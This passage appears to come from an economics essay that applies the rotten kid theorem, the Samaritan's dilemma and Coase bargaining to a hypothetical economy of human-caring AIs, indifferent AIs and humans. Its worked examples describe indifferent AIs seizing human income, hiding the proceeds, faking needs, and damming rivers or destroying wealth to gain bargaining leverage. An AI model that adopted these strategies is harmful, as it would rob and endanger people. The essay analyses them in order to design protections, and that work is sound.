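This example violates an assumption that Dijkstra (2007) states in *Samaritan versus rotten kid*. An altruist can give to others but cannot take from them, and the theorem holds only where that limit makes no difference. In the model in Cremer and Roeder's (2014) *Rotten Spouses, Family Transfers and Public Goods*, even parents who care about a child as much as about themselves leave a bequest only if they are richer than the child. *Operative Gift and Bequest Motives* derives conditions under which people who care about both their parents and their children give nothing to either.

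How rich a giver must be depends on how it wants to divide the total. Suppose it wants to divide total income M in fixed proportions, with a fraction w_i for agent i, whose own income is m_i. It makes agent i a gift only if w_i M > m_i. For the theorem to apply, this must be true of every selfish agent, so it must also be true of their sum. If w is the fraction that the giver wants all the selfish agents to have between them, and s is the fraction they already own, the condition is

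w > s.

In the swapped example, the indifferent AI owns 83 per cent of everything, but the caring AI wants it to have only a third. Even meeting the condition w > s is only a minimum requirement, because each gift must also exceed what the recipient could gain by doing harm.

The condition is very hard to meet when caring systems are a minority. Suppose there are ten AI systems with 10 units each, nine of them indifferent, and humans have nothing. The caring AI would have to want the nine to have more than 90 of the 100 units. Caring equally about everyone would not be enough, because an impartial giver gives only to those who are poorer than average. An equal split among the eleven parties would give each about 9.1 units, and every indifferent AI already has 10. The caring AI would therefore give 5 units to the humans and nothing to anyone else. Having several such caring systems among the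 ten would not help, since the equal share would still be 9.1.

Greater wealth would help the caring AI protect humans. If the nine indifferent systems still earn 10 units each, an equal split gives them more than that once the caring AI earns more than 20. If each of them could gain 1 unit by harming humans, the equal share would have to exceed 11, so the caring AI would need more than 31 units, about a quarter of the economy. A few caring systems can therefore be enough only if they hold a much larger share of the wealth than their number suggests, and they may lose that wealth to competition.

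### Tastes beyond income

Becker's theorem can also fail when the giver is rich, if selfish agents care about anything besides their own consumption. Bergstrom found the exact condition under which such tastes do no damage. As before, x_i is agent i's consumption and a is the list of everyone's actions. Selfish agents will act in the common interest, for any giver to whom their welfare is a normal good, if and only if their utilities can be written as

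u_i = A(a)x_i + B_i(a).

A(a) is the value of a unit of consumption. It can depend on what everyone has done, but it must be the same for every agent. B_i(a) is what agent i gets from the actions directly, such as enjoyment or fatigue, and can differ between agents. Because A(a) is the same for everyone, the giver can move utility from one agent to another one for one, whatever the agents have done. Bergstrom calls this conditional transferable utility. The proof then works as before, with the sum of all utilities in place of total income.

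The B_i term allows for some odd tastes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a giver divides 100 units of income between an indifferent AI and humans, choosing the split that maximizes the product of their utilities (which is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms, as in the earlier examples). Each gets 50. The AI likes flooding valleys, and a flood would please it as much as 4 extra units of income but destroy 10 units. The giver would then split the remaining 90 units by giving humans 47 and the AI 43, which the pleasure of the flood would bring up to 47. The AI is better off with 50, so it leaves the valley alone.

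Now suppose that the AI uses the floodwater to run a machine that makes every unit of income 20 per cent more valuable to it, and gets no pleasure from the flood itself. Total income again falls from 100 to 90. The giver still splits it equally, because multiplying one party's utility by 1.2 does not change which division makes the product largest. Each party receives 45 units. The humans' welfare falls from 50 to 45, while the AI's rises from 50 to 54 because each unit is now worth 1.2 to it. The giver is also worse off, since the product drops from 2,500 to 2,430, but it could not do better with any other division of the 90 units.

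With fixed shares, an AI in this position would destroy up to a sixth of all income to make its own share go 20 per cent further, however many other parties there were. It gains as long as 1.2 times the fraction of total income that remains is more than 1.

Dijkstra describes this kind of failure in terms of prices. The giver is in effect buying welfare for others, and the machine lowers the price of a unit of the AI's welfare from 1 unit of income to 0.83. The giver can reach its preferred outcome only if selfish agents cannot manipulate the price of their own welfare. Some givers would not respond to the lower price. One that insisted on equal welfare would give the AI 40.9 units of income and the humans 49.1, which would leave both with a welfare of 49.1 and make the machine a bad investment. But for this to deter the indifferent AI from investing in the machine, the caring AI would need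 to hold that view of fairness, and the indifferent AI would need to know that it did.

Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, shows that the theorem can fail in a domestic case Becker had used to support it. A husband controls the family's money and reads in bed with a light that keeps his selfish wife awake. While he is away, an electrician offers to disable the light permanently, without the husband ever finding out why it stopped working. Becker thought the wife would refuse because losing the light would make her husband worse off, and he would then give her less, even though he did not blame her. Bergstrom shows that with reasonable utility functions she gains by accepting, even after her husband has adjusted his gifts. This is because losing the light changes how much of his own welfare the husband must give up to increase hers, as well as making the couple poorer.

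Shared goods can have the same effect. In another of Bergstrom's examples, two people have $3 between them and can buy a shared good for $2. The purchase doubles the value of each remaining dollar to the first person and quadruples it to the second. If a giver splits the remaining money equally, each person has a welfare of 1.5 without the good. With it, the first has 1 and the second has 2. The second person would buy it if they could, but the giver in the flood example would prefer them not to, because the product of the two welfares falls from 2.25 to 2. AI systems might similarly disagree about a power grid or a fleet of satellites that was worth more to some of them than to others.

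AI systems with strange goals would not necessarily violate the condition. Bergstrom's survey explains that economists can treat wealth as the only good if everything people want is for sale at fixed prices and they share no goods. An AI that wants prime numbers and an AI that wants paperclips would then both want more money. A goal such as covering a continent with telescopes also fits the formula if the AI would accept some sum of money instead. If it would accept no sum, gifts cannot influence it.

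The greater danger is that AI systems will be good at improving themselves. An AI searching for primes might design chips that do only that, and so find more primes per unit of income. Such chips are a multiplier, like the machine in the flood example. They do no harm if the AI can get them cheaply and without hurting anyone. But if the chip factory needs the humans' river, the giver's response may not be enough to protect it.

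### Allowing for diminishing returns

Transferable utility also implies that an extra unit of income is worth as much to a rich agent as to a poor one. Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, object that this rules out ordinary risk aversion. They propose a weaker condition, almost transferable utility, under which each agent's welfare can be a concave function of Bergstrom's expression, so that it rises more slowly as the agent gets richer. For example, if each of two agents has welfare equal to the square root of its income, the sum of their welfare levels depends on how income is divided, but the sum of the squares always equals total income. If someone destroys 10 of 100 units, the sum of the squares falls from 100 to 90, however the giver divides what is left.

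Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, prove that the theorem holds for such agents if the giver also treats the recipients' welfare as what economists call Hicksian substitutes. This means that if one recipient becomes more expensive to help, and the giver gets just enough extra income to make up for it, the giver provides more welfare to each of the others. A giver that treats two recipients as a package, and helps both less when one becomes expensive, doesn't meet this condition. The condition is met by any giver that maximises a sum of terms, one for each recipient, in which extra welfare counts for less the better off that recipient already is.

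That is a small concession for a more realistic theorem, since many AI goals would have diminishing returns. A thousandth telescope, for example, may add less than the first. But the theorem still fails in the flood example. Gugl and Leroux show that an agent can have a reason to misbehave if an action makes some divisions of welfare possible and others impossible. The AI's machine does this with square roots too, because it increases the AI's welfare when the AI gets most of the income and reduces humans' welfare when they get most of it.

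### All-or-nothing choices

Gifts that deter small harms may not deter large ones. In the original example, the caring AI earns 100, the indifferent AI 8 and humans 12. Suppose the indifferent AI can steal from the caring AI, again wasting half of what it takes. If it steals 10 units, its own income rises to 13, but the total falls to 115 and each party ends up with 38.3 instead of 40. If it takes over the caring AI's whole business and steals all 100, it has 58 and no longer needs gifts. It gains from theft only if it can steal more than 64 units.

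Other large choices change who has power over how income is divided. Bergstrom credits Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak with finding that the theorem fails dramatically when families face discrete choices, such as whether to move house or have a child. *Efficiency in Marriage* (Lundberg and Pollak, 2003) explains that a decision made today can affect each spouse's bargaining power later. A couple may then turn down a change that would make them better off in total, because one spouse fears ending up in a weaker position. The problem would disappear if the other spouse could make a binding promise not to exploit the advantage, but spouses can seldom do this.

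A dam across the humans' river is also a discrete choice. Suppose it would reduce total income from 120 to 110 units. If the caring AI still divided the total equally three ways, the dam's owner would get 36.7 units instead of 40 and would not build it. But if being able to cut off the humans' water let the owner insist on 45 units, it would build the dam. The theorem requires the giver to have the final say over who gets what, and the caring AI would lose that once the owner controlled the water. If the change were more gradual, the caring AI might notice the shift in power and respond before it had gone far.

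### Hidden income, hidden effort and unknown preferences

A giver doesn't need to know who caused a loss, as long as it knows everyone's income. Hiding the proceeds of a seizure therefore matters more to an indifferent AI than hiding the seizure itself. Suppose it seizes the humans' 12 units, wastes 6 and conceals the other 6. The caring AI sees incomes of 100 for itself, 8 for the indifferent AI and 0 for the humans, and gives enough to leave each party with 36. With its hidden 6 units, the indifferent AI has 42, which is 2 more than if it had left the humans alone. In general, if an agent wastes half of what it seizes and hides the rest, it gains from seizure whenever it receives less than half of the visible total.

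Effort is also hard to observe. Suppose the indifferent AI could earn 9 more units by doing work that it dislikes as much as losing 5 units. (An AI might dislike a task that takes attention away from its own goals.) A giver that knew about the dislike would compensate the AI for it, and all three parties would gain. A giver that sees only income would divide the extra 9 units equally. The AI would then receive 3 units, less than the 5 needed to offset its dislike, so it would not do the work.

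*Tough Love for Lazy Kids*, by Slavík and Wiseman (2017), models parents whose children would shirk if they could count on large transfers. The parents make up for only part of a fall in income when the children are young, and later leave equal bequests whatever each child has earned. This approach may suit lazy children, but it is risky with children who might rob each other, because a fixed bequest, like an unconditional subsidy, gives them no reason not to.

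The caring AI must also know what the others want. If it gives more to those with greater needs, an indifferent AI has a reason to exaggerate its needs. By inventing a hardship worth 6 units, the indifferent AI could raise its share of the 120 units from 40 to 44, leaving 38 each for the caring AI and the humans.

The indifferent AI must also know the caring AI's preferences. Suppose it thinks the caring AI values all three parties equally with probability p, and otherwise cares only about itself and humans. As before, seizing the humans' income costs the indifferent AI 2 units in the first case and gains it 6 in the second. If it wants to maximise its average income, it holds back only if 2p > 6(1 − p), so p must be more than 0.75. A caring AI that did value indifferent AIs would therefore want to prove it, perhaps by letting them inspect how it makes decisions, while one that cared only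 about itself and humans would want to appear to care about everyone.

### Chains of gifts

A few caring systems could not make large gifts to everyone, but they might have some indirect influence through chains of gifts like the one in Becker's footnote. If many such chains crossed, everyone might have a stake in everyone else's income.

Bernheim and Bagwell (1986), in *Is Everything Neutral?*, show how far this reasoning would go. They start from Robert Barro's argument that government borrowing has no real effect on families whose members make gifts to one another. If the state cuts taxes today and raises them for the next generation, parents pass the tax cut on to their children, who use it to pay the higher taxes. They add that children have two parents, who usually come from different families. Suppose two unrelated people each give 10 units to a grandchild they share, and the government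 moves 4 units from the first person to the second. The first now gives 6 and the second gives 14, so the grandchild still gets 20 and neither grandparent's consumption changes.

Marriages would connect almost everyone in this way. Bernheim and Bagwell estimate that, in a generation of 25 million couples, links between parents and children alone would join more than 86 per cent of the couples in a single network. Adding links through grandchildren would join all but about 1,100 couples. If all these people made gifts to each other and could see what others did, gifts would cancel out the effect of almost any tax or transfer, and even prices would not matter. Gifts would also undo a pure theft, because it too is a transfer.

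Bernheim and Bagwell regard this conclusion as absurd and take it as evidence that the assumptions behind it are false. They suspect that most people would rather win $1,000 in a lottery than learn that a sibling had won it. If gifts linked the two siblings as the theory assumes, they would not care which of them won. The result is also weaker than Becker's theorem, because it implies that gifts cancel out transfers but not that people behave efficiently. Gifts within a network could undo every tax while some people in it still worked too little or wasted resources that others needed.

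The chains break partly because altruists in a large network have little reason to give. Suppose a caring AI gives 10 units to a group of humans who pool their income with 999 other groups. Only about 0.01 units would reach the humans it wanted to help. An AI that cared about that group in particular would keep the money, so nothing would pass along the chain. The same thing happens in Bernheim and Bagwell's model of three generations, where the middle generation gives to its children but the oldest gives nothing, despite having the same kind of preferences.

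Small losses at each link would also weaken long chains. If each person passes on 90 per cent of any change in income, 81 per cent is left after two links but only 12 per cent after twenty. Abel and Bernheim (1991), in *Fiscal Policy with Impure Intergenerational Altruism*, ask whether such losses could remove the absurd results about a whole population while preserving Barro's result, which might depend on much shorter chains.

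Gifts can still connect people on a smaller scale. *Altruism in Networks* (Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet, 2017) models people who care about their friends and support those who are poorer. In the model, when incomes change only slightly, everyone connected by actual gifts acts as if they pooled their incomes. An indifferent AI could belong to such a group only if it were poor enough for someone to support it, and only at the end of a chain of gifts, because it would never pass anything on. The result covers only small changes in income, so pooling can't be relied on to protect against a seizure so large that the AI no longer needs gifts.

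Selfish agents might instead form a link by sharing something they all use. Cornes and Silva (1999), in *Rotten Kids, Purity and Perfection*, found that selfish siblings in a single family would contribute efficiently to a shared good if a parent made gifts to them afterwards. Cremer and Roeder extend this idea to a selfish married couple, each of whom has an altruistic parent. When a spouse gives up an hour's wages to do housework, their parent makes up half the loss with a larger bequest. If the spouses earn the same wage, this leads them to do the efficient amount of housework, and all four people end up with equal consumption even if one parent is richer.

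This happens because the spouse with the richer parent does more of the housework. Suppose one spouse's parent has 60 units of wealth and the other's has 50, and the housework costs 20 units in lost wages. The spouse with the richer parent does 15 units' worth and the other does 5, which offsets the 10-unit difference in wealth. If the parents' wealth differed by 30, the spouse with the richer parent could do all the housework and still not close the gap. Only that spouse would contribute, and the outcome would no longer be efficient.

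The result is also fragile when the siblings differ. *Comment on Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection* (Chiappori and Werning, 2002) shows that in the original game between siblings, they almost never all contribute. The main exception is when they are exactly alike. In Cremer and Roeder's model, unequal wages almost always make the outcome inefficient, though only slightly if the wages are similar. Two indifferent AI systems with similar abilities and rich patrons might run a shared data centre efficiently under this arrangement. Humans who produce nothing could not join, because the arrangement evens out wealth by changing how much work each side does.

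## Where the theorem fails: the order of moves

The rotten kid theorem requires the giver to move last. In the earlier example, the caring AI has an income of 100, the indifferent AI 8 and humans 12. If the caring AI makes its gifts at the start of the year, it gives 32 units to the indifferent AI and 28 to the humans, so each party can expect to have 40. The indifferent AI then seizes the humans' 12 units of income, wasting half, and ends the year with 46. The caring AI can share its remaining 40 units with the humans, but it can no longer withhold anything from the indifferent AI.

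Hirshleifer's reply to Becker, *Shakespeare vs. Becker on Altruism* (1977), illustrates this with King Lear, who gives his kingdom to his daughters and then depends on how they treat him. As Collins summarises the argument, an egoist who moves last will probably exploit the altruist, who should therefore be less generous.

In an economy that continues for many years, no one permanently has the last move, because each gift follows one year's conduct and precedes the next year's. An indifferent AI therefore behaves well only to receive future gifts. If it expects the caring AI to be bankrupt by December, it has no reason to behave well in November.

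### The Samaritan's dilemma

A giver that waits to see who needs help gives others a reason to need it. The economist James Buchanan named this problem in a 1975 essay, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. His Samaritan would like a poor man to work, but prefers to help him whether or not he does. The man knows this, so he takes the money and stays at home. The man would go to work if the Samaritan refused to help, but the Samaritan would first have to watch him go hungry.

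According to an article in the economics magazine ProMarket about the essay, Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to refuse help. He wanted them to follow a rule of helping only those who make an effort, even when that was painful, and he hoped constitutional rules could support them if their courage failed.

Idleness would matter much less in a machine economy, because humans would have little useful work to avoid. But Buchanan applied the same reasoning to property rights. An owner who loses less by tolerating theft than by punishing it will tolerate it, and thieves will learn that they can steal safely. Suppose an indifferent AI takes 2 units a year from human land, and the caring AI would lose 3 units by punishing it. Each year the caring AI does better to compensate the humans and leave the theft unpunished, so the thefts continue.

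### Saving too little

The dilemma also arises when recipients can choose between spending now and saving. Lindbeck and Weibull (1988), in *Altruism and Time Consistency*, showed that when one or both of two parties care about the other, one may free-ride on the other's concern and leave both worse off than they could have been. Bruce and Waldman (1990), in *The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma*, extended Becker's model to two periods and found the same kind of waste.

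The following numbers are an illustration. A recipient has 60 units to spread over two periods. The giver has 100 units in the second period, and shares them so that both consume the same amount then. If the recipient saves s, the two of them share 100 + s, and with logarithmic utility the recipient's welfare is

ln(60 − s) + ln((100 + s)/2).

At s = 0, saving one more unit lowers the recipient's welfare by 1/60 today and raises it by only 1/100 later. The recipient therefore saves nothing and consumes 60 today and 50 later, while the giver keeps 50. Without a giver, the recipient would have saved 30.

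*Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Lagerlöf, 2002) likens the giver's response to a tax on saving. Here the tax rate is 50 per cent, because the gift shrinks by half a unit for every unit the recipient saves.

Now suppose the giver can commit itself in advance to a gift of about 49.5 units, whatever the recipient does. The recipient then has 109.5 units in all and consumes about 54.8 in each period. It is exactly as well off as with 60 and then 50, and the giver keeps about 50.5. Commitment gains the giver only half a unit, because 60 and 50 were already close to an even split. Other assumptions make the gain much larger:

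| | Recipient consumes, without commitment | Giver keeps, without commitment | Giver keeps, with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60, then 50 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Recipient starts with 90 | 90, then 50 | 50 | 55.8 |
| Recipient can borrow against the gift | 80, then 40 | 40 | 46.9 |
| Savings double in value between periods | 55, then 55 | 55 | 64.4 |
| Two recipients with 60 each | 60, then 33.3 each | 33.3 | 41.1 |

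In every row, the committed gift leaves the recipients exactly as well off as before. The doubling of savings matters most in a fast-growing machine economy, where a unit that humans spend today could have been worth many units later. More recipients also make the problem worse, because each shares the benefit of its saving with all the others. With two recipients, the tax on saving is already two thirds.

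In Bruce and Waldman's model, the child can also take an action that changes the whole family's income, as in Becker's original problem. If the parent makes a gift in the second period, the child takes the action that is best for family income but still saves too little. Lagerlöf quotes their conclusion that "rotten kids actually act rotten in at least one dimension".

Even the good behaviour can disappear if the recipient wants to borrow but cannot. Suppose the recipient in the original example can take 8 units in the first period by doing something that makes the giver lose 10 in the second. It would then consume 68 and 45, which it prefers to 60 and 50. The recipient benefits from the harm because it spends the 8 units before the giver decides how much to give. If it could borrow, it would already have brought forward as much spending as it wanted, and the total loss of 2 units would deter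 it.

Whether the dilemma arises also depends on how much the giver cares. In Lagerlöf's model the two parties have equal wealth, the recipient values later consumption at a fraction β of earlier consumption, and the giver puts a weight α on the recipient's welfare. If α is below about one third, the recipient expects no gift and saves properly. If α is above 1/(1 − β), the giver cares so much that it would not want the recipient to save anyway. The dilemma arises for any α in between, which at β = 0.9 is a range from about one third to ten. A moderately caring AI would almost certainly fall in that range.

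Lagerlöf also finds that it can help if the giver doesn't know how much a recipient will need later. Someone who expects to need a lot has more reason to save, so saving becomes evidence of need, and recipients with great needs save more than they would if the giver knew their needs. This reduces the waste unless the giver is very altruistic, in which case these recipients may save too much. Recipients with small needs still save nothing.

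### When to move first and when to move last

Becker's theorem implies that an altruist should wait, which conflicts with the case for early commitment in Buchanan's dilemma. Dijkstra reconciles the two by asking when each order of moves lets the altruist reach its best outcome, whatever its exact preferences.

Moving first works for the altruist if and only if each selfish agent's action affects, on balance, only that agent's own welfare. A recipient with a fixed gift then bears all the losses from its own idleness or overspending, so it chooses what the altruist would want. Moving last works if and only if selfish agents cannot manipulate the price of their own welfare. The machine in the flood example violated this condition. Overspending violates it too, because a recipient with no savings gets more welfare from each unit of gift than one with savings, which lowers the price.

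A small example shows what the first condition rules out. Suppose an indifferent AI takes x units of river water, which are worth 6x − x² to it and cost the caring AI 2x to replace. If the caring AI has already fixed its gift to the indifferent AI, the indifferent AI maximizes its own gain by taking 3 units, for a joint gain of 9 − 6 = 3. If the caring AI gives afterwards and the indifferent AI's share rises with the joint gain, the indifferent AI takes 2 units, for a joint gain of 8 − 4 = 4.

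*Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (2002), an earlier version of Dijkstra's paper, adds that if an altruist cannot reach its best outcome by moving last, the result is also inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Dijkstra applies the two conditions to governments, concluding that a government needs to bind itself to a policy if the Samaritan's dilemma holds, but does best to choose whatever policy seems right at the time if the rotten kid theorem holds.

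A caring AI would face both situations at once. It has a reason to give to the indifferent systems only after they act, because their actions affect others. But humans who own little and have little power mostly affect themselves when they decide how much to save, which is a reason to fix the AI's gifts to them before they decide.

### Who pays for human upkeep

An AI that reliably looks after humans may pay for things that others would have paid for. Suppose humans need 2 units a year to live, and an indifferent AI earns 3 units a year from live performances that only humans can give. Without a caring AI, the indifferent AI would pay the 2 units to keep its performers alive. If it knows that a caring AI will feed them, it pays nothing and keeps all 3. The caring AI then spends 2 units without making the humans any better off.

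The same thing can happen with damage. An indifferent AI that depended on human performers would object if a neighbour dammed their river. Once a caring AI is sure to replace the water, the indifferent AI no longer objects. The neighbour then builds a dam that is worth 1 unit to it, and the caring AI spends 3 units replacing the water. This can happen without anyone threatening the humans, because the indifferent systems leave human welfare out of their calculations when someone else always repairs the damage.

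Under the theorem, this wouldn't happen if the caring AI also made large gifts to the neighbour, but a caring minority usually can't afford them, so it would face the disadvantages of moving last without the benefit.

Caring systems may also spend less on humans because they rely on one another to spend. Suppose each AI system has 10 units and the preferences from the first section, with θ = 0.2. One system alone would spend 2 units on humans. If there are two and each decides separately, each spends only 1.1, because the other's spending has already met part of the need. Humans receive 2.2 units from two caring systems, 2.4 from ten, and never more than 2.5 from any number. Ten caring systems would all prefer an agreement to spend 2 units each, which would give humans 20. The number of caring systems therefore matters less than whether they can coordinate. This calculation assumes that all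 of them want the same humans to do well and don't mind which system pays. A system that valued its own giving would spend more.

A caring minority might even make humans worse off than they would be with no caring systems. The economist Kaushik Basu calls this the Samaritan's curse. *Individual versus group morality* (Mohanty and Roy, 2024) examines it in games where two powerful players choose at the same time and their choices determine the payoff of a powerless bystander. In Basu's example, the bystander gets 4 if neither player cares about it, 8 if both do, and only 2 if the player in one particular position is the only one who cares. If players meet at random and know each other's preferences, the bystander's average payoff falls slightly as the caring share of the population rises from zero to one sixth, returns to its original level at one third, and then keeps rising.

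The curse arises because a player who starts to care behaves differently, and the selfish player adjusts. For example, an indifferent AI might filter a river thoroughly for its own factory. If a caring neighbour is sure to filter it just well enough for the factory, the indifferent AI stops filtering, and humans drink dirtier water than before.

Basu chose his payoffs to produce this result, so his example is not evidence of how common it is. Mohanty and Roy describe a large class of games in which it never happens if players know each other's preferences. If they don't, it happens only when caring players value each further improvement in the bystander's welfare much more than the last, and so take risks that the bystander would not take. A caring AI with logarithmic concern for humans instead values each further improvement less than the last.

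Humans themselves might rely too much on a caring AI. Suppose the recipients in the two-period example are humans, who can spend 3 units now on a sea wall that will prevent 5 units of damage later. They would get only half of the benefit, because the caring AI would reduce its gift by 2.5. They would rather have 60 now and 50 later than 57 now and 52.5 later, so they would not build the wall. They have the same reason to buy too little insurance.

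Selling land may be the most serious form of this. Humans who expected a caring AI to support them could sell their land to indifferent systems, live well on the money for a few years and then live on the AI's gifts. Each sale might make sense for the seller. But the sellers would lose the property that could protect them if the caring AI failed, and the AI would have to support more people with no income of their own.

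### Commitment by software

People find it hard to commit to a future gift, and harder still to refuse help to someone in need. An AI might find both easier. It could hand its money to a program that makes fixed payments and that everyone can inspect, or it could change its own preferences. Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011) study a human version of the second method, in which parents shape their children's preferences so that the children will want to support them in old age. They find that this "hard-wiring," as they call it, can partly make up for children's inability to make binding promises.

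A caring AI may not need to make a promise if it can transfer the money early and lock it up. In the original two-period example, suppose it signs over 49.8 units that humans cannot touch until the second period. If the humans spend all 60 of their own units in the first period, the caring AI will add only 0.2, and they will have 60 and then 50 as before. If they save 5.1 units instead, they will have 54.9 in each period, which they prefer, and the caring AI will keep 50.2. Lagerlöf notes that economists have used the Samaritan's dilemma to justify such illiquid gifts, as well as compulsory social insurance.

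A fixed gift is dangerous if something unexpected happens. Suppose a disaster destroys 30 units of the humans' second-period income after everyone has made plans. A flexible giver would share the loss, leaving itself and the humans with 35 each. A giver committed to giving exactly 49.5 would leave the humans with about 25 and keep twice as much for itself.

Fixed gifts to humans can also encourage theft from them, even if the caring AI still gives to the indifferent AI last. In the earlier example, the caring AI has an income of 100, the indifferent AI has 8 and the humans have 12. This time the caring AI fixes its gift to the humans at 28, then gives the indifferent AI enough to leave the two AIs with equal amounts. Without a seizure, the humans and both AIs end up with 40 each. If the indifferent AI seizes the humans' 12 units and wastes half, it has 14 and the caring AI has 72 after the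 gift to the humans, so each AI ends up with 43. The humans end up with only 28. The indifferent AI gains from the theft because the humans' gift doesn't change, which leaves them to bear the whole loss.

So the caring AI would need a more complicated commitment, to compensate humans for losses that others inflict on them but not for losses they could have avoided by saving. A footnote in Dijkstra's 2002 version mentions a general form of this, proposed by Pollak, in which the parent makes the child a take-it-or-leave-it offer that specifies both the child's action and the parent's gift. Such an offer combines the advantages of both orders of moves, as long as the recipient would rather accept than refuse. An indifferent AI would refuse if it could gain more by seizure than the caring AI could afford to pay.

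Help can also take a form that avoids the dilemma. Sescon argues in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort, not when it makes that effort more productive. If a caring AI paid half the cost of the sea wall, humans would pay 1.5 units for a benefit of 2.5, so they would build it.

All these conditional arrangements require the caring AI to know why humans are poor, not just how much everyone has. It would have to distinguish a bad harvest from a neglected farm, and a theft from a foolish sale. Others could exploit its mistakes. An indifferent AI that would lose the caring AI's gifts if it seized human land might instead persuade the owners to sell it for very little. Under the rule, the caring AI would then treat the loss as the owners' own fault.

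## Bargaining models: paying indifferent AI systems to leave humans alone

A caring AI could pay indifferent systems not to cause a loss to humans, rather than compensating humans afterwards and working out who was to blame. Unlike the giver in Becker's model, it would not need to care about the systems it pays. In these models, the indifferent AI causes harm as a by-product of doing something useful to it, such as building a solar farm on human farmland. An AI that threatens harm only to extract payment raises further problems. Numbers without a source are illustrative.

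### The price of restraint

Suppose an indifferent AI would gain g from a use of resources that harms humans, and a caring AI would give up as much as v to keep them safe. Without a deal, the indifferent AI gains g and the caring AI gets nothing. If the caring AI instead pays a price P for the humans to be left alone, the indifferent AI is better off by P − g and the caring AI by v − P. Both gain only if P lies between g and v, so a deal is possible only if v exceeds g.

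Nash bargaining selects the price that maximises the product of the two gains,

(P − g)(v − P).

The two gains always add up to v − g, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting P − g equal to v − P gives

P = (v + g)/2.

With v = 30 and g = 10, the price is 20 and each side gains 10.

Bargaining power may also be unequal. Harstad (2013), in *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, models payments to the owners of tropical forests for not cutting them down. In the simplest case, the price is (1 − α)g + αv, where g is the seller's gain from cutting, v is what conservation is worth to the buyer, and α is the seller's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. If an indifferent AI would gain 10 units from harming humans and α = 0.9, the caring AI would pay 28 of the 30 units that human safety is worth to it.

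Paying indifferent AI systems to leave humans alone takes less wealth than deterring them with gifts. In an earlier example, nine indifferent systems earned 10 units each, and each could gain 1 unit by harming humans. An impartial caring AI needed more than 31 units for its gifts to deter them. If it can instead pay each system slightly more than 1 unit for restraint, it needs slightly more than 11 units in total, including the 2 that humans need to live.

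The caring AI might have to pay much more than that, because the price depends on v as well as g. If g were only 0.1 and v were still 30, the price with equal bargaining power would be about 15. A deal to prevent a harm that is almost worthless to the indifferent AI is therefore easy to reach but may still be expensive. Competition between sellers doesn't lower the price here as it normally would, because if any of nine neighbours could dam the river, the caring AI has to pay all nine, and each can hold out for more.

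### Who has to pay

The formula assumes that an indifferent AI is free to harm humans unless someone pays it not to. If a court reliably prevents the harm instead, humans are safe even if talks break down, so the caring AI pays nothing. Even if the caring AI could sell permission to use the land, no sale would happen, because it would want at least 30 units and the indifferent AI would offer at most 10. Humans are safe with or without the court, but without it the caring AI pays 20 units.

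According to the Coase theorem, costless bargaining would be efficient no matter who held the rights at the start. In *Property Rights and the Efficiency of Bargaining*, Segal and Whinston (2013) treat property rights as the default position from which people bargain, and study how that default affects whether bargaining succeeds. The default would matter greatly to humans because v cannot exceed the caring AI's wealth. A caring AI with 8 units could not pay someone enough to give up a harmful action worth 10 to them, however much it cared about humans. If an enforced ban prohibited the action, the caring AI would not have to pay anything.

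The outcome also depends on who can waive the ban. If the land were worth 40 to the indifferent AI and the caring AI could sell permission, they would agree on a price of 35 and the humans would lose the land. This would be efficient only in that it suits the two AI systems. If permission had to come from the humans, they could refuse any price.

A ban that works half the time halves the payment that the two AIs agree on. If talks break down, the indifferent AI can expect 5 units and the caring AI can expect 15, so they settle on a payment of 10 units instead of 20. A caring AI might therefore do better to spend money on courts and guards than on payments.

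An indifferent AI also has reasons to change the default. If it doubled its gain from the harm to 20, for instance by designing better solar panels for that land, it would raise the price from 20 to 25. It might even destroy wealth if doing so also weakened the caring AI's bargaining position. Suppose the two systems have 100 units to divide and each would have 20 if talks failed (its disagreement point). Nash bargaining gives each 50. If the indifferent AI destroyed 10 units and the disagreement points stayed the same, each would get 45, so it would have no reason to destroy them. In the 2007 version of *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, Elisabeth Gugl shows more generally that when utility is almost transferable and disagreement points stay the same, any change in what two parties can produce leaves both better off or both worse off under Nash bargaining. But if destroying the 10 units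 also reduced the caring AI's disagreement point to zero, the indifferent AI would get 55.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether people with different values could reach a very good future by trading, notes that the outcome of bargaining depends heavily on who has power and what would happen without an agreement, both of which can change. That is a reason to establish an early ban on harming humans, while humans still have something to bargain with.

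### Several caring AI systems

Suppose three human-caring AI systems each value human safety at 12, and an indifferent AI would gain 20 from harming humans. Together the three would pay up to 36 to prevent the harm, but none of them would pay 20 alone. Human safety is a public good for them, because all three benefit from it whether or not they helped to pay.

If the three human-caring systems bargain as a single buyer, the price is 28. Each pays about 9.3 and is about 2.7 better off. But two buyers would be enough, because together they are willing to pay up to 24. They would pay 22, or 11 each, and gain 1 each. The third would pay nothing and gain 12, so each system would prefer to be the one that stays out.

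Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that in a truly voluntary agreement, everyone first decides whether to take part, and those who do then bargain. In their model of a public good, the results range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient. The example with three caring systems has the same range of results. If two of them know that the third will stay out, both take part, because the deal would fail without either of them. If all three decide independently and reason in the same way, each takes part with a probability of about 18 per cent, and the humans are safe only about 8 per cent of the time. All three might also stay out because each expects the others to.

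Dixit and Olson find that even very small bargaining costs can prevent the efficient outcome. In this example, the two buyers would no longer gain from the deal if taking part cost each of them slightly more than 1 unit. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that contracts between two parties are always efficient in their model, but contracts among three or more can fail if participation is voluntary. A single caring AI with 36 units to spend on human safety would therefore be more reliable than three with 12 each.

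Conditional pledges could solve the problem. Each caring AI promises to pay 8 units if both of the others promise the same, and otherwise nothing. The indifferent AI gets 24 units, which is 4 more than it would gain from the harm, and each caring AI is 4 units better off. A caring AI that refuses to pledge can no longer rely on the others to pay, because their pledges lapse and the harm goes ahead.

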